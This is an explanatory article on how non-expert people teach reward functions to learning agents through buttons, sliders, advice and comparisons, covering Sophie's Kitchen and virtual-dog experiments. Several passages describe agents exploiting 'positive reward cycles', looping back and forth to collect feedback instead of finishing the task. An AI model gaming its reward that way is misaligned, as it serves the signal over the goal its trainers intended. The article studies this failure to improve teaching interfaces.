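# How non-expert people teach a reward function through simple feedback interfaces

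## What it means to teach a reward function through a narrow interface

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a numerical score called the reward. A programmer usually writes the reward function, the rule that assigns this score. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write it well. A reward function for arranging a kitchen, for example, would have to score every possible arrangement. In reward learning, the agent starts without the reward function and estimates it from what people do or from how they judge what the agent does.

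*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes teaching by reward as open to people "without programming skills or complicated instruction". By then, people had already used it to train agents in Tetris and in a simulated cooking task. The idea has since spread much further with language models, whose developers mostly ask people to compare two outputs. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) notes that such comparisons have become so common that many researchers use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean only learning from preferences.

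The person (the teacher) sends the agent (the learner) little information, such as a click, a slider position, or an arrow. The reward function that the learner has to recover from this feedback can be very large. The learner has to make up for the missing information with assumptions about the teacher, and those assumptions cause many of the problems in this field.

### A robot on coloured tiles

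A robot on a floor of 5 by 5 tiles can illustrate the basic terms. The tile it stands on is its *state*, and its four *actions* are moving up, down, left and right. Each tile is white, red or green. Stepping onto a white tile gives a reward of 0, stepping onto a red one gives -1, and stepping onto a green one gives 10 and ends the task. The rule that assigns these rewards is the *reward function*. A *reward map* shows this function on the floor, with one colour per tile. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each state, and it can be drawn as an arrow on every tile.

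Now the robot is in the bottom row, with the green tile two steps to its right, a red tile in between, and white tiles everywhere else. It can cross the red tile and arrive in two moves, or go around through the row above, which takes four moves and touches only white tiles on the way.

The better route depends on the *discount factor*, a number γ from 0 to 1 that shrinks a reward for every step the robot waits for it. At γ = 0.9, the shortcut is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and the detour 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the robot should cross the red tile. At γ = 0.99, waiting hardly matters. The shortcut is worth 8.9 and the detour about 9.7, so the robot should take the detour. At γ = 0, only the next tile counts. The robot then avoids the red tile but has no reason to head for the green one, because every white neighbour is worth the same.

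These totals are *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state is the discounted reward the robot can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

Q(state, action) = reward now + γ × (best Q-value available in the next state)

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, use honey to explain the difference between reward and long-run value. Eating honey is rewarding. Opening the jar isn't, but an animal that has learned that honey follows will give the opening a high value. On the grid at γ = 0.9, the step up from the starting tile earns no reward but has a long-run value (Q-value) of 7.29. So when an onlooker calls that step "good", she can hardly be reporting the reward on the tile.

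### What each interface can carry

| Interface | The teacher picks from | She can express | She cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve/disapprove button | two signals, or no press | whether she welcomes what just happened | how strongly, which part of it, or what would have been better |
| Slider | a range of numbers | strength of approval | her reasons, or how her scale lines up with someone else's |
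| Choice among arrows | the directions open on a tile | which move is right there | how much worse the other moves are, and why |
| Demonstration | every path she could take | a whole run of right moves | how bad the mistakes are, or what to do in places she never visits |
| Comparison of two clips | the two clips on the screen | which one she prefers | by how much, or whether either is any good |
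| Thumbs up or down on an answer | two signals, usually optional | pleasure or annoyance with the whole answer | which sentence caused it |

Metz and colleagues sort feedback along nine dimensions, a few of which matter a lot for simple interfaces. A button press is absolute, meaning that it applies to one piece of behaviour, and anything the teacher compares that behaviour with is in her head. When she chooses between two clips, the standard of comparison is on the screen. A press also has to respond to something, so a teacher with a button cannot praise a move that the robot never tries, though she could demonstrate it. If pressing is optional, not pressing can mean that she agrees, and Metz and colleagues suggest that a teacher who gives an optional thumb rating probably had a strong reaction.

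A button press that means yes or no can be guaranteed to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. Suppose a robot knows only that each of the 25 tiles on a floor is one of three kinds. There are 3^25 possible maps, about 847 billion, so identifying the right one takes about 39.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 3^25). No scheme of questions can therefore guarantee finding the map in fewer than 40 answers, and even 40 requires carefully designed questions about many tiles at once. Asking about one tile at a time, first "Is it red?" and then, if necessary, "Is it white?", takes about 42 answers on average if the three kinds are equally common, and 50 at worst. Praising and blaming a robot's moves will normally take more presses than that, because the robot keeps crossing tiles that earlier presses have already settled and because people misclick.

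Other interfaces are wider, at least in theory. One choice among four arrows carries at most 2 bits. A slider with 101 stops carries up to 6.7 bits, but only if the teacher uses all the stops equally and means something by the difference between 63 and 64. A demonstration of eight such moves can carry up to 16 bits.

Prior knowledge reduces the number of answers needed much faster than a better interface does. If the robot knows that exactly one tile is green and the rest are white, only 25 maps remain and five answers are enough. Practical methods use this kind of knowledge, typically by assuming that reward depends on a few features such as colour, so a learner that finds the reward for one red tile can apply it to every red tile.

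Under that assumption, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how many reward functions stay possible after different kinds of feedback on a small grid. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations left the fewest, because a single demonstration is evidence against every alternative path at once. With unlimited queries, comparisons left the fewest, because they can rank two bad paths against each other, while a demonstration only separates the best path from the rest. The simulated teacher never made mistakes, which makes every interface look better than it otherwise would, perhaps by different amounts. Still, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) had reported a compatible result from separate simulations, in which demonstrations were the best feedback to request early on and comparisons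 became best later, for fine-tuning.

### Why right behaviour doesn't prove a right reward function

Suppose the teaching works and the robot walks exactly as it should. It may still have the wrong reward function.

At γ = 0.9, the best route on the first floor crosses the red tile. That route would also be best if red tiles carried no penalty or a penalty of 1.7, so a person who demonstrates or praises it gives the robot no way to distinguish these penalties. On a rearranged floor, the robot starts in the bottom left corner, the green tile is in the bottom right, and three red tiles fill the gap between them. If the penalty is 1, going straight is worth 4.58 and going around is worth 5.90, so the robot should go around, but a robot that has concluded there is no penalty will go straight across the red tiles.

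Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the possible paths in one environment do not differ in some respect that affects the reward elsewhere, even unlimited feedback in that environment leaves part of the reward undetermined. To learn that part, the learner needs feedback from a different environment.

Some differences between reward functions don't affect optimal behaviour. Doubling every reward is an obvious example. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a less obvious one. Each tile is given a number, its potential, and every move earns a bonus equal to the discounted potential of the tile the robot enters minus the potential of the tile it leaves. If a tile's potential is minus the number of steps to the green tile, then on the first floor the step onto the red tile brings a bonus of 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.1, so its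 reward changes from −1 to +0.1. The reward for the first step of the detour changes from 0 to −0.7. Anyone comparing the two sets of rewards would think they came from people with opposite feelings about red tiles. But the bonuses, discounted like any other reward, add up to exactly 2 on either route, so the shortcut is still better by 0.71 and the best policy doesn't change.

Ng and colleagues also show that no other kind of addition is safe in every environment. They trace some well-known bugs to bonuses that break the rule. If the robot earns something for each step towards the goal and loses nothing for stepping back, it can collect reward forever by moving back and forth (a positive reward cycle). The theorem is still the reference point in 2026. However, Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee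 covers potentials that stay fixed over time, while feedback in current systems changes during training.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats the remaining ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. A robot that will always stay on the first floor and start from the same tile can safely learn the wrong penalty for red tiles, but the same error is not safe in a robot that will be moved to another house. Teaching a policy is therefore different from teaching a reward function, and a person giving feedback with a button may not know which she is doing.

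### Three readings of "good"

On the first floor, the robot steps up, away from the red tile, and the teacher presses "good". A learner could interpret that feedback in at least three ways.

The learner could treat the press as a reward, worth say +1, and look for the policy that earns the most presses over time. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a person in place of the reward function. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, call such a learner reward-maximising. Its Q-value for the step up is the feedback it received plus the discounted feedback it expects later. The danger, which Knox and Stone state in general terms, is that an agent can do very well on its own learning objective and badly on the task the trainer had in mind.

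A learner could treat a button press as a judgment about the correct action, for example that "up" is correct on this tile. Ho and colleagues call this learner action-signalling. It considers every policy the teacher might be trying to teach and gives more credence to those under which she would have pressed the button she did. It uses further presses only as evidence, whereas a learner that treats presses as reward tries to collect more of them. If the whole task is to pull the right lever once, the two learners behave alike, and no experiment could tell which of them a teacher has in mind. They behave differently when the task has several states to pass through.

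Or the learner could treat the press as evidence of what the teacher wants. Going up is slower than going right, and almost the only reason to do it is to avoid the red tile, so the teacher probably dislikes red tiles. This inference is more speculative than a verdict on the action, but it also helps on other tiles and other floors, where a verdict about "up" on one tile is useless.

In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues think that people treat praise more as information to interpret than as a reward to collect. In their example, a toddler is struggling to open a box when her mother smiles, encourages her, and has to leave. We expect the child to keep trying, because she took the smile as a sign that she was making progress. If encouragement were only a reward, she should lose interest once it stopped, as an animal abandons a path where there is no more honey. This familiar scene is only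 suggestive evidence about how people learn. How people intend their praise when they teach is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

### Learning from a teacher who makes mistakes

A learner that treats a press as evidence usually updates its beliefs by Bayesian inference. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function (the prior), multiplies each prior by the probability that the teacher would have given this signal if that candidate were the true one, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

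The middle step requires a model of the teacher. If she always chose the best option, one slip would rule out the truth for good. Most work therefore assumes a noisy chooser, the *Boltzmann* model, in which better options are more likely but none is impossible:

P(choice | reward function) = exp(β × reward of the choice) / sum of exp(β × reward of each option)

Here β measures how reliable the teacher is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option.

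Suppose the learner is sure about everything on the first floor except whether the penalty for a red tile is 1 or 4, which it considers equally likely. The teacher watches one clip of the shortcut and one of the detour, and prefers the detour. With γ = 0.9, the detour is worth 7.29 either way, while the shortcut is worth 8 if the penalty is 1 and 5 if it is 4. With β = 1, the chance that she picks the detour is 1 / (1 + e^0.71) ≈ 0.33 if the penalty is 1 and 1 / (1 + e^−2.29) ≈ 0.91 if it is 4. Her choice therefore raises the learner's probability that the penalty is 4 from 0.5 to 0.91 / (0.91 + 0.33), about 0.73. A second identical choice would raise it to 0.88. If the learner had assumed a very reliable teacher, with β = 5, a single choice would have raised it to 0.97. How much the learner concludes from the same choice thus depends on β, which somebody had to guess.

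*Inverse reinforcement learning* applies this procedure to demonstrations. In the Bayesian version, for each candidate reward function, the learner calculates how probable each move along the path would be, using Q-values in place of immediate rewards, and multiplies the probabilities together.

Jeon and colleagues noticed that the same formula covers far more than clips and demonstrations, provided one can say which options the person was choosing between and what robot behaviour each option stands for. For the button, they let "good" stand for what the robot did and "bad" for what the teacher had expected it to do, because studies had found that people reward and punish relative to what they expected. A press then becomes a comparison of two clips, one of which the teacher only imagines. If she expected the shortcut and got the detour, her "good" is worth the same 0.73 as before. If she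 expected something else, the value may differ, and the learner cannot see what she expected. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that whenever nobody shows the person her options, the learner may get them wrong. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still uses the scheme to describe six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections.

Jeon and colleagues give a reasonable argument for the exponential form, deriving it as the description that assumes the least about someone who on average comes within a fixed distance of the best choice. But the form treats errors as random, so no value of β can describe a teacher who presses "good" out of kindness and errs in the same direction every time.

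### Literal and teacher-aware learners

The plain Boltzmann teacher chooses what is good according to the true reward function, without considering how the learner will interpret her choice. Real teachers often seem to consider this. In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found in two experiments that people systematically changed their behaviour when they were teaching a task rather than just doing it. On the grid, someone who wants the robot to notice a red tile might walk right up to it and then conspicuously go round it.

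In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) distinguish two models of the person teaching. A *literal* teacher just acts well according to the true reward function, while a *pedagogic* teacher chooses her signals to inform the learner. Learners can be modeled in two corresponding ways. A *literal learner* takes each signal at face value, without considering why the teacher chose it. A *teacher-aware learner* assumes she chose it to be helpful and infers more from it as a result.

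Jeon and colleagues give the example of a person who tells a robot, "Do not go into the water." The robot could obey by never moving again, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stay put. A learner that takes this into account sets off along the bank. The same reasoning applies when the feedback is an arrow instead of words. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning (2021)* describes a study in which a person looks at the learner's current reward map and picks the most helpful arrow, so a teacher-aware learner can also learn from the arrows the person did not pick.

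The extra conclusions are only as reliable as the assumption behind them. In that study, teacher-awareness brought no benefit when the arrows came from a teacher who chose at random, very likely because the learner over-interpreted them. Milli and Dragan prove that, for a broad class of cooperative games, literal interpretation is more robust when the learner may be wrong about which kind of teacher it has.

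### Who the teachers are

"Non-expert" in this research means someone without training in programming or machine learning. Most participants have been crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, or university students. Neither group is representative of the people who might one day correct a household robot. Both are used to screens and to following instructions, and they have little at stake because they don't have to live with the results of what they teach.

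A deeper limit is that many experiments of this kind measure how well people can pass on a goal someone else gave them. Knox and Stone say that in real use the person decides what the agent should do, but for their experiments they told the trainers which task to teach. This is sensible, because a researcher can score what the learner picked up only against an answer known in advance. But we can't infer much from such experiments about people who are still working out what they want, and for matters of taste, as Metz and colleagues point out, there may be no true reward function to find.

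## Sophie's Kitchen: a reward slider used for advice and encouragement

Several early programs that learned from praise and punishment added the person's signal to the reward function. This assumes that people reward and punish what the learner has just done. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested that assumption in the mid-2000s with a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen.

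### The game

The player has to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake on its own. Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and has five objects to work with: flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. It can turn left or right, pick an object up, put it down, or use the object it is holding on another one. To bake the cake, it has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray, and put the tray in the oven. *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz's doctoral thesis (2006), lists one way to do this in 28 actions. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt with a reward of −1. Every state before the cake is done also carries a penalty of 0.04, to encourage short recipes.

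Besides these built-in rewards, the player can send her own. She holds down the mouse button and drags up to make a green bar (positive) or down to make a red one (negative), and releasing the button sends a number between −1 and 1. Sophie doesn't wait for the reward. If the player starts dragging on an object, the reward attaches to that object. The instructions explained this as "Sophie, this is what I'm talking about". The learning algorithm didn't use the attachment and treated every reward the same way. The researchers included the option only to find out what people were trying to communicate.

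Eighteen people played. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average, which the researchers call above average, so some were not really novices. The instructions explained that players could only send Sophie feedback, not tell her what to do. They trained her for as long as they liked and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake she could then make alone. Seventeen succeeded in teaching her the task. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some analyses cover only 13 players.

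### Rewards for the next step

Under the instructions, a reward attached to an object was supposed to be about the object Sophie had just used. For eight players, fewer than half of these rewards were about that object. Many explained in interviews that they had clicked on the object they wanted Sophie to use next. A reward for something the learner has not done yet is called an *anticipatory reward*.

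To see how common this was, the researchers counted positive rewards attached to the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. Fifteen of the 18 players gave at least one. Thomaz and colleagues argue that such a reward could only be guidance, since an empty bowl or tray on the shelf in front of Sophie is not part of any good recipe beyond the starting position. This is slightly too strong, because in the 28-step recipe Sophie turns back to the shelf to fetch the tray, which is still empty, and a player who clicked on it then might have been praising the turn. Some players also said they never understood what object rewards meant. But the interviews support the researchers' reading, and the count leaves out any anticipatory reward that a player sent without clicking on an object.

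### How Q-learning misreads an anticipatory reward

Sophie used Q-learning, a standard method that starts with a guess for every Q-value and corrects one of them after each action:

new Q(state, action) = old Q + 0.3 × (reward + 0.75 × best Q in the next state − old Q)

The 0.3 is the learning rate, which sets how far each correction goes, and 0.75 is the discount factor.

Suppose all Q-values are 0 and everything is on the shelf. Sophie picks up the flour and puts it down again. The player wants it to take the bowl next, so she clicks on the bowl and sends +1. Leaving out the small penalty for each step, the following happens:

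1. The last action Sophie completed was putting down the flour, so that action gets the reward. Its Q-value rises to 0.3 × (1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0) = 0.3.
2. Picking up the bowl, which is what the player meant, keeps its Q-value of 0 because Sophie has not done it yet.
3. Sophie may now happen to pick up the bowl. If the player feels that she has already given her approval and sends nothing, the Q-value of that action is still 0.
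4. The next time Sophie picks up the flour in the starting state, this leads to a state in which an action worth 0.3 is available. The Q-value of picking up the flour therefore rises to 0.3 × (0.75 × 0.3) = 0.0675.

Sophie is now more likely to pick up the flour and put it down again, but no more likely to take the bowl. If the player had waited until Sophie had the bowl and then sent the same +1, the Q-value of taking the bowl would have risen to 0.3.

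The harm from a misplaced reward depends on what Sophie had just done. If it had just turned to the shelf to fetch the tray, the reward would have gone to a useful action. Seventeen of the 18 players got their cake, so the misreadings rarely if ever prevented success in this game, but we don't know how much they slowed learning.

### More reward than punishment

On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, which counts against the researchers' first suspicion that she earned more praise as she improved. The imbalance matters because a learner that gives heavy weight to future rewards may keep collecting them instead of finishing the task if it gets too much reward along the way.

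Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. Players may have treated Sophie as a social being that needed encouragement, and some said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have given up on punishment because Sophie didn't visibly react to it. After a negative reward, Q-learning lowers the estimated value of the action Sophie took, but the player sees no change until Sophie is in the same state again.

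The number of rewards players gave per action also rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected them to tire of giving feedback. It averaged 0.77 over the whole session. (Sophie's algorithm treated an unrewarded action as neutral, whatever the player meant by not rewarding it.) Players said they gave more rewards once they realised that it was helping. Many described Sophie as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements. This is a fair description of Q-learning, whose results often become visible only when the agent starts again after a failure. Unfortunately, as Thomaz and colleagues point out, standard reinforcement learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones.

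Use of object rewards, by contrast, declined. Many players tried them at first, decided that they "did not seem to be working", and stopped. Attaching a reward to an object did in fact have no effect, so the decline is poor evidence that people no longer wanted to guide Sophie. They may just have given up on a control that did nothing. For designers, the lesson is that people will use a control to say what they want, even if written instructions give it a different meaning, and will judge it by how the learner visibly responds.

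### A separate button for advice

In the follow-up, players still sent rewards with the left mouse button, but Thomaz also let them right-click an object to draw a yellow square around it, meaning "Pay attention to this!" Sophie paused for 1.5 seconds before each action to wait for this signal. If it came, Sophie chose at random among the available actions involving that object. Otherwise, Sophie chose by Q-values as before. The signal influenced which actions Sophie tried but did not directly change the Q-values, which Sophie updated using the rewards that followed.

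Thomaz compared players who had both channels with players who could only send rewards. The degrees of freedom in her tests imply 28 players in total.

| Average per player | Rewards only | Rewards and guidance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 28.5 | 14.6 | 49% |
| Actions needed to learn the task | 816 | 368 | 55% |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 | 38% |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 | 41% |
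| Different states visited | 124 | 63 | 50% |

All these differences were large and statistically significant in one-tailed tests, which test for an effect only in the expected direction. Going by the averages, a larger share of attempts failed with guidance (about four fifths) than without it (about two thirds). Guided players still had fewer failures in total because they reached their first success sooner and then needed only about three or four attempts to finish the job, counting that success, compared with about ten for the others.

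Thomaz's own training sessions suggest that the yellow square helped by sparing Sophie from trying irrelevant objects. Thomaz trained ten agents with guidance and ten without on a simplified version of the task, always giving exactly one reward after every action. She never used the slider for guidance in either condition, yet the agents with guidance needed 39% fewer actions, a gain that can only have come from the guidance itself. The players may also have benefited from cleaner rewards, since they no longer had to use the slider for guidance, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

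We also cannot tell from the new version of the game whether players stopped sending anticipatory rewards, because it had no object rewards, which had made the habit visible. Another version let players direct a reward at the robot itself, separately from the general situation. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising Thomaz and Breazeal's later journal article *Teachable Robots*, reports that this evened out the amounts of positive and negative reward. MacQuarrie gives no figures, but the result fits the idea that part of the surplus of positive reward had been encouragement.

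The other explanation was that players felt ignored when they punished Sophie, so the researchers made Sophie reverse its last action, when it could, after a reward below −0.25. For example, it would put down what it had just picked up. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, describe negative feedback as being about both the past and what the learner should do next. Among 97 online players, the average number of failed attempts fell from 6.9 to 4.4 with this change, and the number of actions before the first success fell from 209 to 165. The total number of actions fell by 12%, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

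Thomaz also tried making it easier to see when Sophie was undecided. Before acting, Sophie looked at each object it was considering, so a lot of looking around meant it was undecided. Players then gave less guidance when Sophie had few options and more when it had many. This is useful because people have limited attention and, without such a cue, can't know where their advice is needed.

### What one kitchen leaves open

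Fifteen of the 18 original players gave anticipatory rewards. The players were not a random sample of the public, and even if they had been, this result would be compatible with anywhere from about 59% to 96% of people doing so. The game may also have encouraged the players' habits, since the instructions said that Sophie "sees" their messages and they could click on objects. People might praise less if they were training a dot on a screen, and might guide less if there were no objects to point at.

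Baking is also a task for which advice is easy to give, since anyone who knows the recipe can tell that Sophie needs the eggs next. Thomaz mentions teaching someone to ride a bicycle, where general feedback is easier to give than precise instructions about the movement. A yellow square would not help much there. Even within Sophie's Kitchen, we can't assume that the size of the benefit is constant, because players who could only send rewards needed an average of 816 actions in the guidance experiment but 256 in the online one.

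### Separating advice from evaluation after Sophie

In *Robot Learning via Socially Guided Exploration*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2007) applied the combination of exploration and guidance to a robot. The robot could learn on its own, driven by novelty and mastery, but could also use a human partner's suggestions.

One alternative to a second channel is to let the same signal also refer to future actions. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* redesigns TAMER, a system that learns to predict a trainer's feedback, so that it accepts feedback on both intended and completed actions. The motivating examples are a child and a dog who get a sharp "no" before they have done anything wrong. A robot that understands such warnings can learn to avoid a mistake without making it first. This approach seems to suit warnings better than suggestions, because a player who rewards the bowl may well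 be proposing something that Sophie had no intention of doing.

*Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) compared advice with evaluation directly. Participants taught an agent to find an injured person in a maze and bring him to the exit while avoiding radiation. In one condition, they said "up", "down", "left" or "right". The agent followed each instruction for a set number of steps, like a ball that keeps rolling after a push, then went back to its own reinforcement learning. It also remembered the instruction and followed it again whenever it returned to the same state, unless the person had since replaced it. In the other condition, participants commented on what the agent had done, with phrases such as "That's great". The agent learned from these comments using Policy Shaping, a method that treats them as information about the right policy.

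All 24 participants trained both agents, in an order that varied between two groups. With advice, the agent earned more reward on average and needed less training time, although people gave a statistically similar number of inputs in both conditions. They also found the agent that took advice less frustrating, more intelligent, and clearer about how it used their input. So the advantage of advice held in a different task with a different algorithm. But the comparison was not entirely even, because the advice consisted of four fixed words, while the comments went through sentiment-analysis software trained on film reviews, which left more room for error. Krening and Feigh also tested advice as a replacement for evaluation, whereas Thomaz tested it as an addition.

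The simulations show why it matters that real people took part. When a simulated teacher gave advice at random 20% of the time, the agent learned a worse policy if it followed each piece of advice for five steps than if it followed each piece for only one. With five steps, the agent kept running into walls and the simulated teacher didn't intervene, whereas a person would have noticed and said something.

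Advice of this kind doesn't teach a reward function. Krening and Feigh wrote the reward function themselves, and the stored directions override the policy the agent would have learned from it. This can be what the person wants. In one simulation, four pieces of advice led the agent around the radiation in 12 steps for a reward of 100, although the shortest route took 10 steps and earned 102. But if someone moved the radiation, the old directions could lead the agent through it.

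*CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) also keeps advice separate from the reward for the task. The teacher gives directional corrections, such as "more to the left", and a neural network learns to predict them. During training, the network adjusts the robot's actions in every second episode, so that the robot comes across useful experiences sooner. In a simulated billiards game, 500 to 1,000 corrections cut the number of training steps by around a third. To get the same speedup by judging shots as good or bad, the teacher had to give five times as many judgments as corrections. In a navigation task where the robot got no positive reward before it reached the goal, the teacher had to give almost ten times as many.

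These ratios come from simulated teachers that always gave the right correction. To test human feedback, Schiavi and colleagues gave 500 corrections themselves in less than 40 minutes, choosing between "already optimal", "clockwise" and "counterclockwise". The resulting policy steered a four-legged robot through real obstacle courses with few collisions. This shows that the interface is practical for its designers, but they did not test it on untrained teachers or compare it with good-or-bad judgments from people. The corrections also worked only for small adjustments. When they tried to adapt a trained policy to a very different building, allowing large corrections reduced its success rate from 68% to 61% and raised its collision rate from 4% to 21%.

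## Training a virtual dog: rewards as messages about right and wrong steps

Thomaz and colleagues worried that a learner given too much praise along the way would keep collecting it and never finish the task, although almost all of their players got the cake baked. In 2019, Ho and colleagues published experiments with a simpler task, in which this failure is easy to produce and measure. They wanted to know whether people give rewards as an incentive for good behaviour or as a way to tell the learner which behaviour is good.

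### The garden and the two learners

A virtual dog starts at the bottom left of a 3-by-3 grid of tiles, and its house is at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The teacher wants the dog to reach the house without trampling the garden, so the correct moves are up, up, right, right. After each move she drags a slider, which runs from a mild shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to a few treats (1).

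For a reward-maximising learner, these numbers are the rewards, so the Q-value of action a on tile s is

Q(s, a) = f + the most it can expect from γf′ + γ²f″ + …

where f is the feedback for this move, and f′ and f″ are the feedback for the next two.

An action-signalling learner instead updates its belief in each policy π that the teacher might have in mind:

P(π | history) ∝ P(π) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π) × …

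On each tile, it adds up the probabilities of the policies that recommend each action and takes the action with the largest total. A policy assigns one move to every tile except the house, where no move is needed. There are 2,592 policies (2³ × 3⁴ × 4), because three corner tiles allow two moves each, four edge tiles allow three, and the middle tile allows four.

The learner also needs a rule for how likely each kind of feedback is. In Ho and colleagues' version, the likelihood of feedback f is 1 / (1 + e^(−2f)) if the move was correct and 1 / (1 + e^(2f)) if it was wrong, so treats are e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely after a correct move as after a wrong one. Suppose the dog is halfway up the left side, where it can go up, down or right, and considers the three equally likely to be correct. It goes up and gets treats, which raises its belief in "up" from 0.33 to 0.79. Getting treats for the same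 move again raises it to 0.96. By the tenth time, the dog has almost nothing left to learn from the treats and no reason to go back for more.

### A loop that pays better than going home

Suppose the teacher gives 1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one, and counts leaving the garden as correct. The dog could walk up, up, right, down, down, left, which takes it through the garden and back to where it started. It earns 1 for each of the first three steps, loses 1 each for entering the garden and staying there, and earns 1 for leaving.

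At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, one lap is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 − 0.729 − 0.656 + 0.590 = 1.915. Each further lap starts six steps later and is worth 0.9⁶ times the one before, so walking in circles forever is worth 1.915 / (1 − 0.9⁶) ≈ 4.09. Going home is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 ≈ 3.44 and ends the game, so a reward-maximising dog should never go home. At γ = 0.5, going home is worth more, at about 1.88 compared with 1.62 for endless laps. The two are equal at γ ≈ 0.87.

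A cleverer dog would find a shorter loop. From the tile halfway up the left side, it can go up, right, down into the garden, and left onto the path again, earning three rewards and only one punishment. This loop is worth more than going home when the discount factor is above about 0.74, and at 0.9 it is worth 5.76 from the starting tile.

Ho and colleagues use the term "positive reward cycle" in two ways. They usually mean any loop that brings the learner back to its starting point with a net gain in reward. In an appendix, they also require the loop to be worth more than the target behaviour. They use this narrower definition to prove that a fixed pattern of feedback with such a cycle cannot teach the target behaviour to a reward-maximising learner. The long loop at γ = 0.5 is a cycle only in the first sense, because the dog gains reward on every lap but still does better by going home.

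A teacher who treats rewards as incentives should soon remove any loop that lets the dog keep gaining reward. She can do this by giving smaller rewards for steps along the way or by punishing wrong steps more, but the simplest way is to reward the dog only when it reaches the goal. A teacher who uses rewards as messages about right and wrong steps has no reason to care about such loops. The experiments rely on this difference.

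### How people used the slider

In the first experiment (1a), 39 people recruited online each gave feedback on 24 single moves, which covered every possible step on the grid. A differently coloured dog made each move, and the moves came in random order.

Ho and colleagues checked five loops for each person. A loop between two neighbouring path tiles counted as positive if the person rewarded both moves. For loops through the garden, they used participants' own judgments, given after the training, of whether a dog would prefer certain sequences, such as two scoldings followed by three praises, to nothing at all. A garden loop counted if the person's feedback around it was at least as good as a sequence they thought a dog would prefer. By this test, 36 of the 39 people "knowingly" produced at least one positive loop, though the word applies only loosely because nobody showed them the loops.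 The six-step loop earned an average of 1.20 slider units per lap.

A cluster analysis, which groups people by the similarity of their feedback, found two common patterns. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as action signalling predicts. Sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished steps into the garden. The remaining eight formed smaller groups. Ho, Littman and colleagues first reported this experiment in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, where they used a different measure of similarity and got groups of 17, 17 and 5. The exact split depends on the method, but the two patterns appear either way. According to that first report, only one person gave feedback suited to a reward-maximising dog.

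Neither hypothesis had predicted that people would reward permitted tiles. Doing so produces worse loops, because a dog that gets 1 for every step on the path can pace back and forth without entering the garden. If the reward for reaching the house is no higher than for any other tile, pacing brings more reward than going home at every discount factor above 0. At exactly 0, both directions along the path are equally good for the dog. These teachers would also confuse a strict action-signalling learner, which would conclude that both "up" and "down" are correct on the same tile. Ho and colleagues suggest that the teachers may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and leaving the route for later, or that they expected the dog to know the difference between path and garden.

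The slider mixed shocks and treats, which are standard reinforcements in animal training, with spoken scolding and praise. Experiment 1b separated them by giving 80 new participants one of two scales. One ran from a shock through a tap and a rub to a biscuit, and the other ran from a harsh scolding to strong praise. A positive cycle appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people who used the first scale and 35 of the 40 who used the second. The average feedback didn't differ detectably either, so people used the two kinds of feedback in much the same way.

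However, each of these 24 dogs made only one move, so none could have walked a loop. The loops appeared only when the researchers combined the feedback given to all 24. Someone who rewards one good step by a dog they will never see again has little reason to plan for what it might do six steps later.

### One dog that improves

In Experiment 2a, 37 people each trained a single dog over eight "game days". They believed their bonus depended on how well the dog would later do on its own, but Ho and colleagues had scripted its behaviour, which was the same for everyone. The dog wandered at random for two days, improved over the next three, walked the correct route on days 6 and 7, and walked the six-step loop on day 8.

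The loop still earned 0.67 on average, and according to the first report, the total was positive for 24 of the 37 people. Participants had only slightly reduced their rewards for the steps along the way as the dog improved. They were aware of what it could do, since their daily ratings of its ability followed the script closely, with an average correlation of 0.95.

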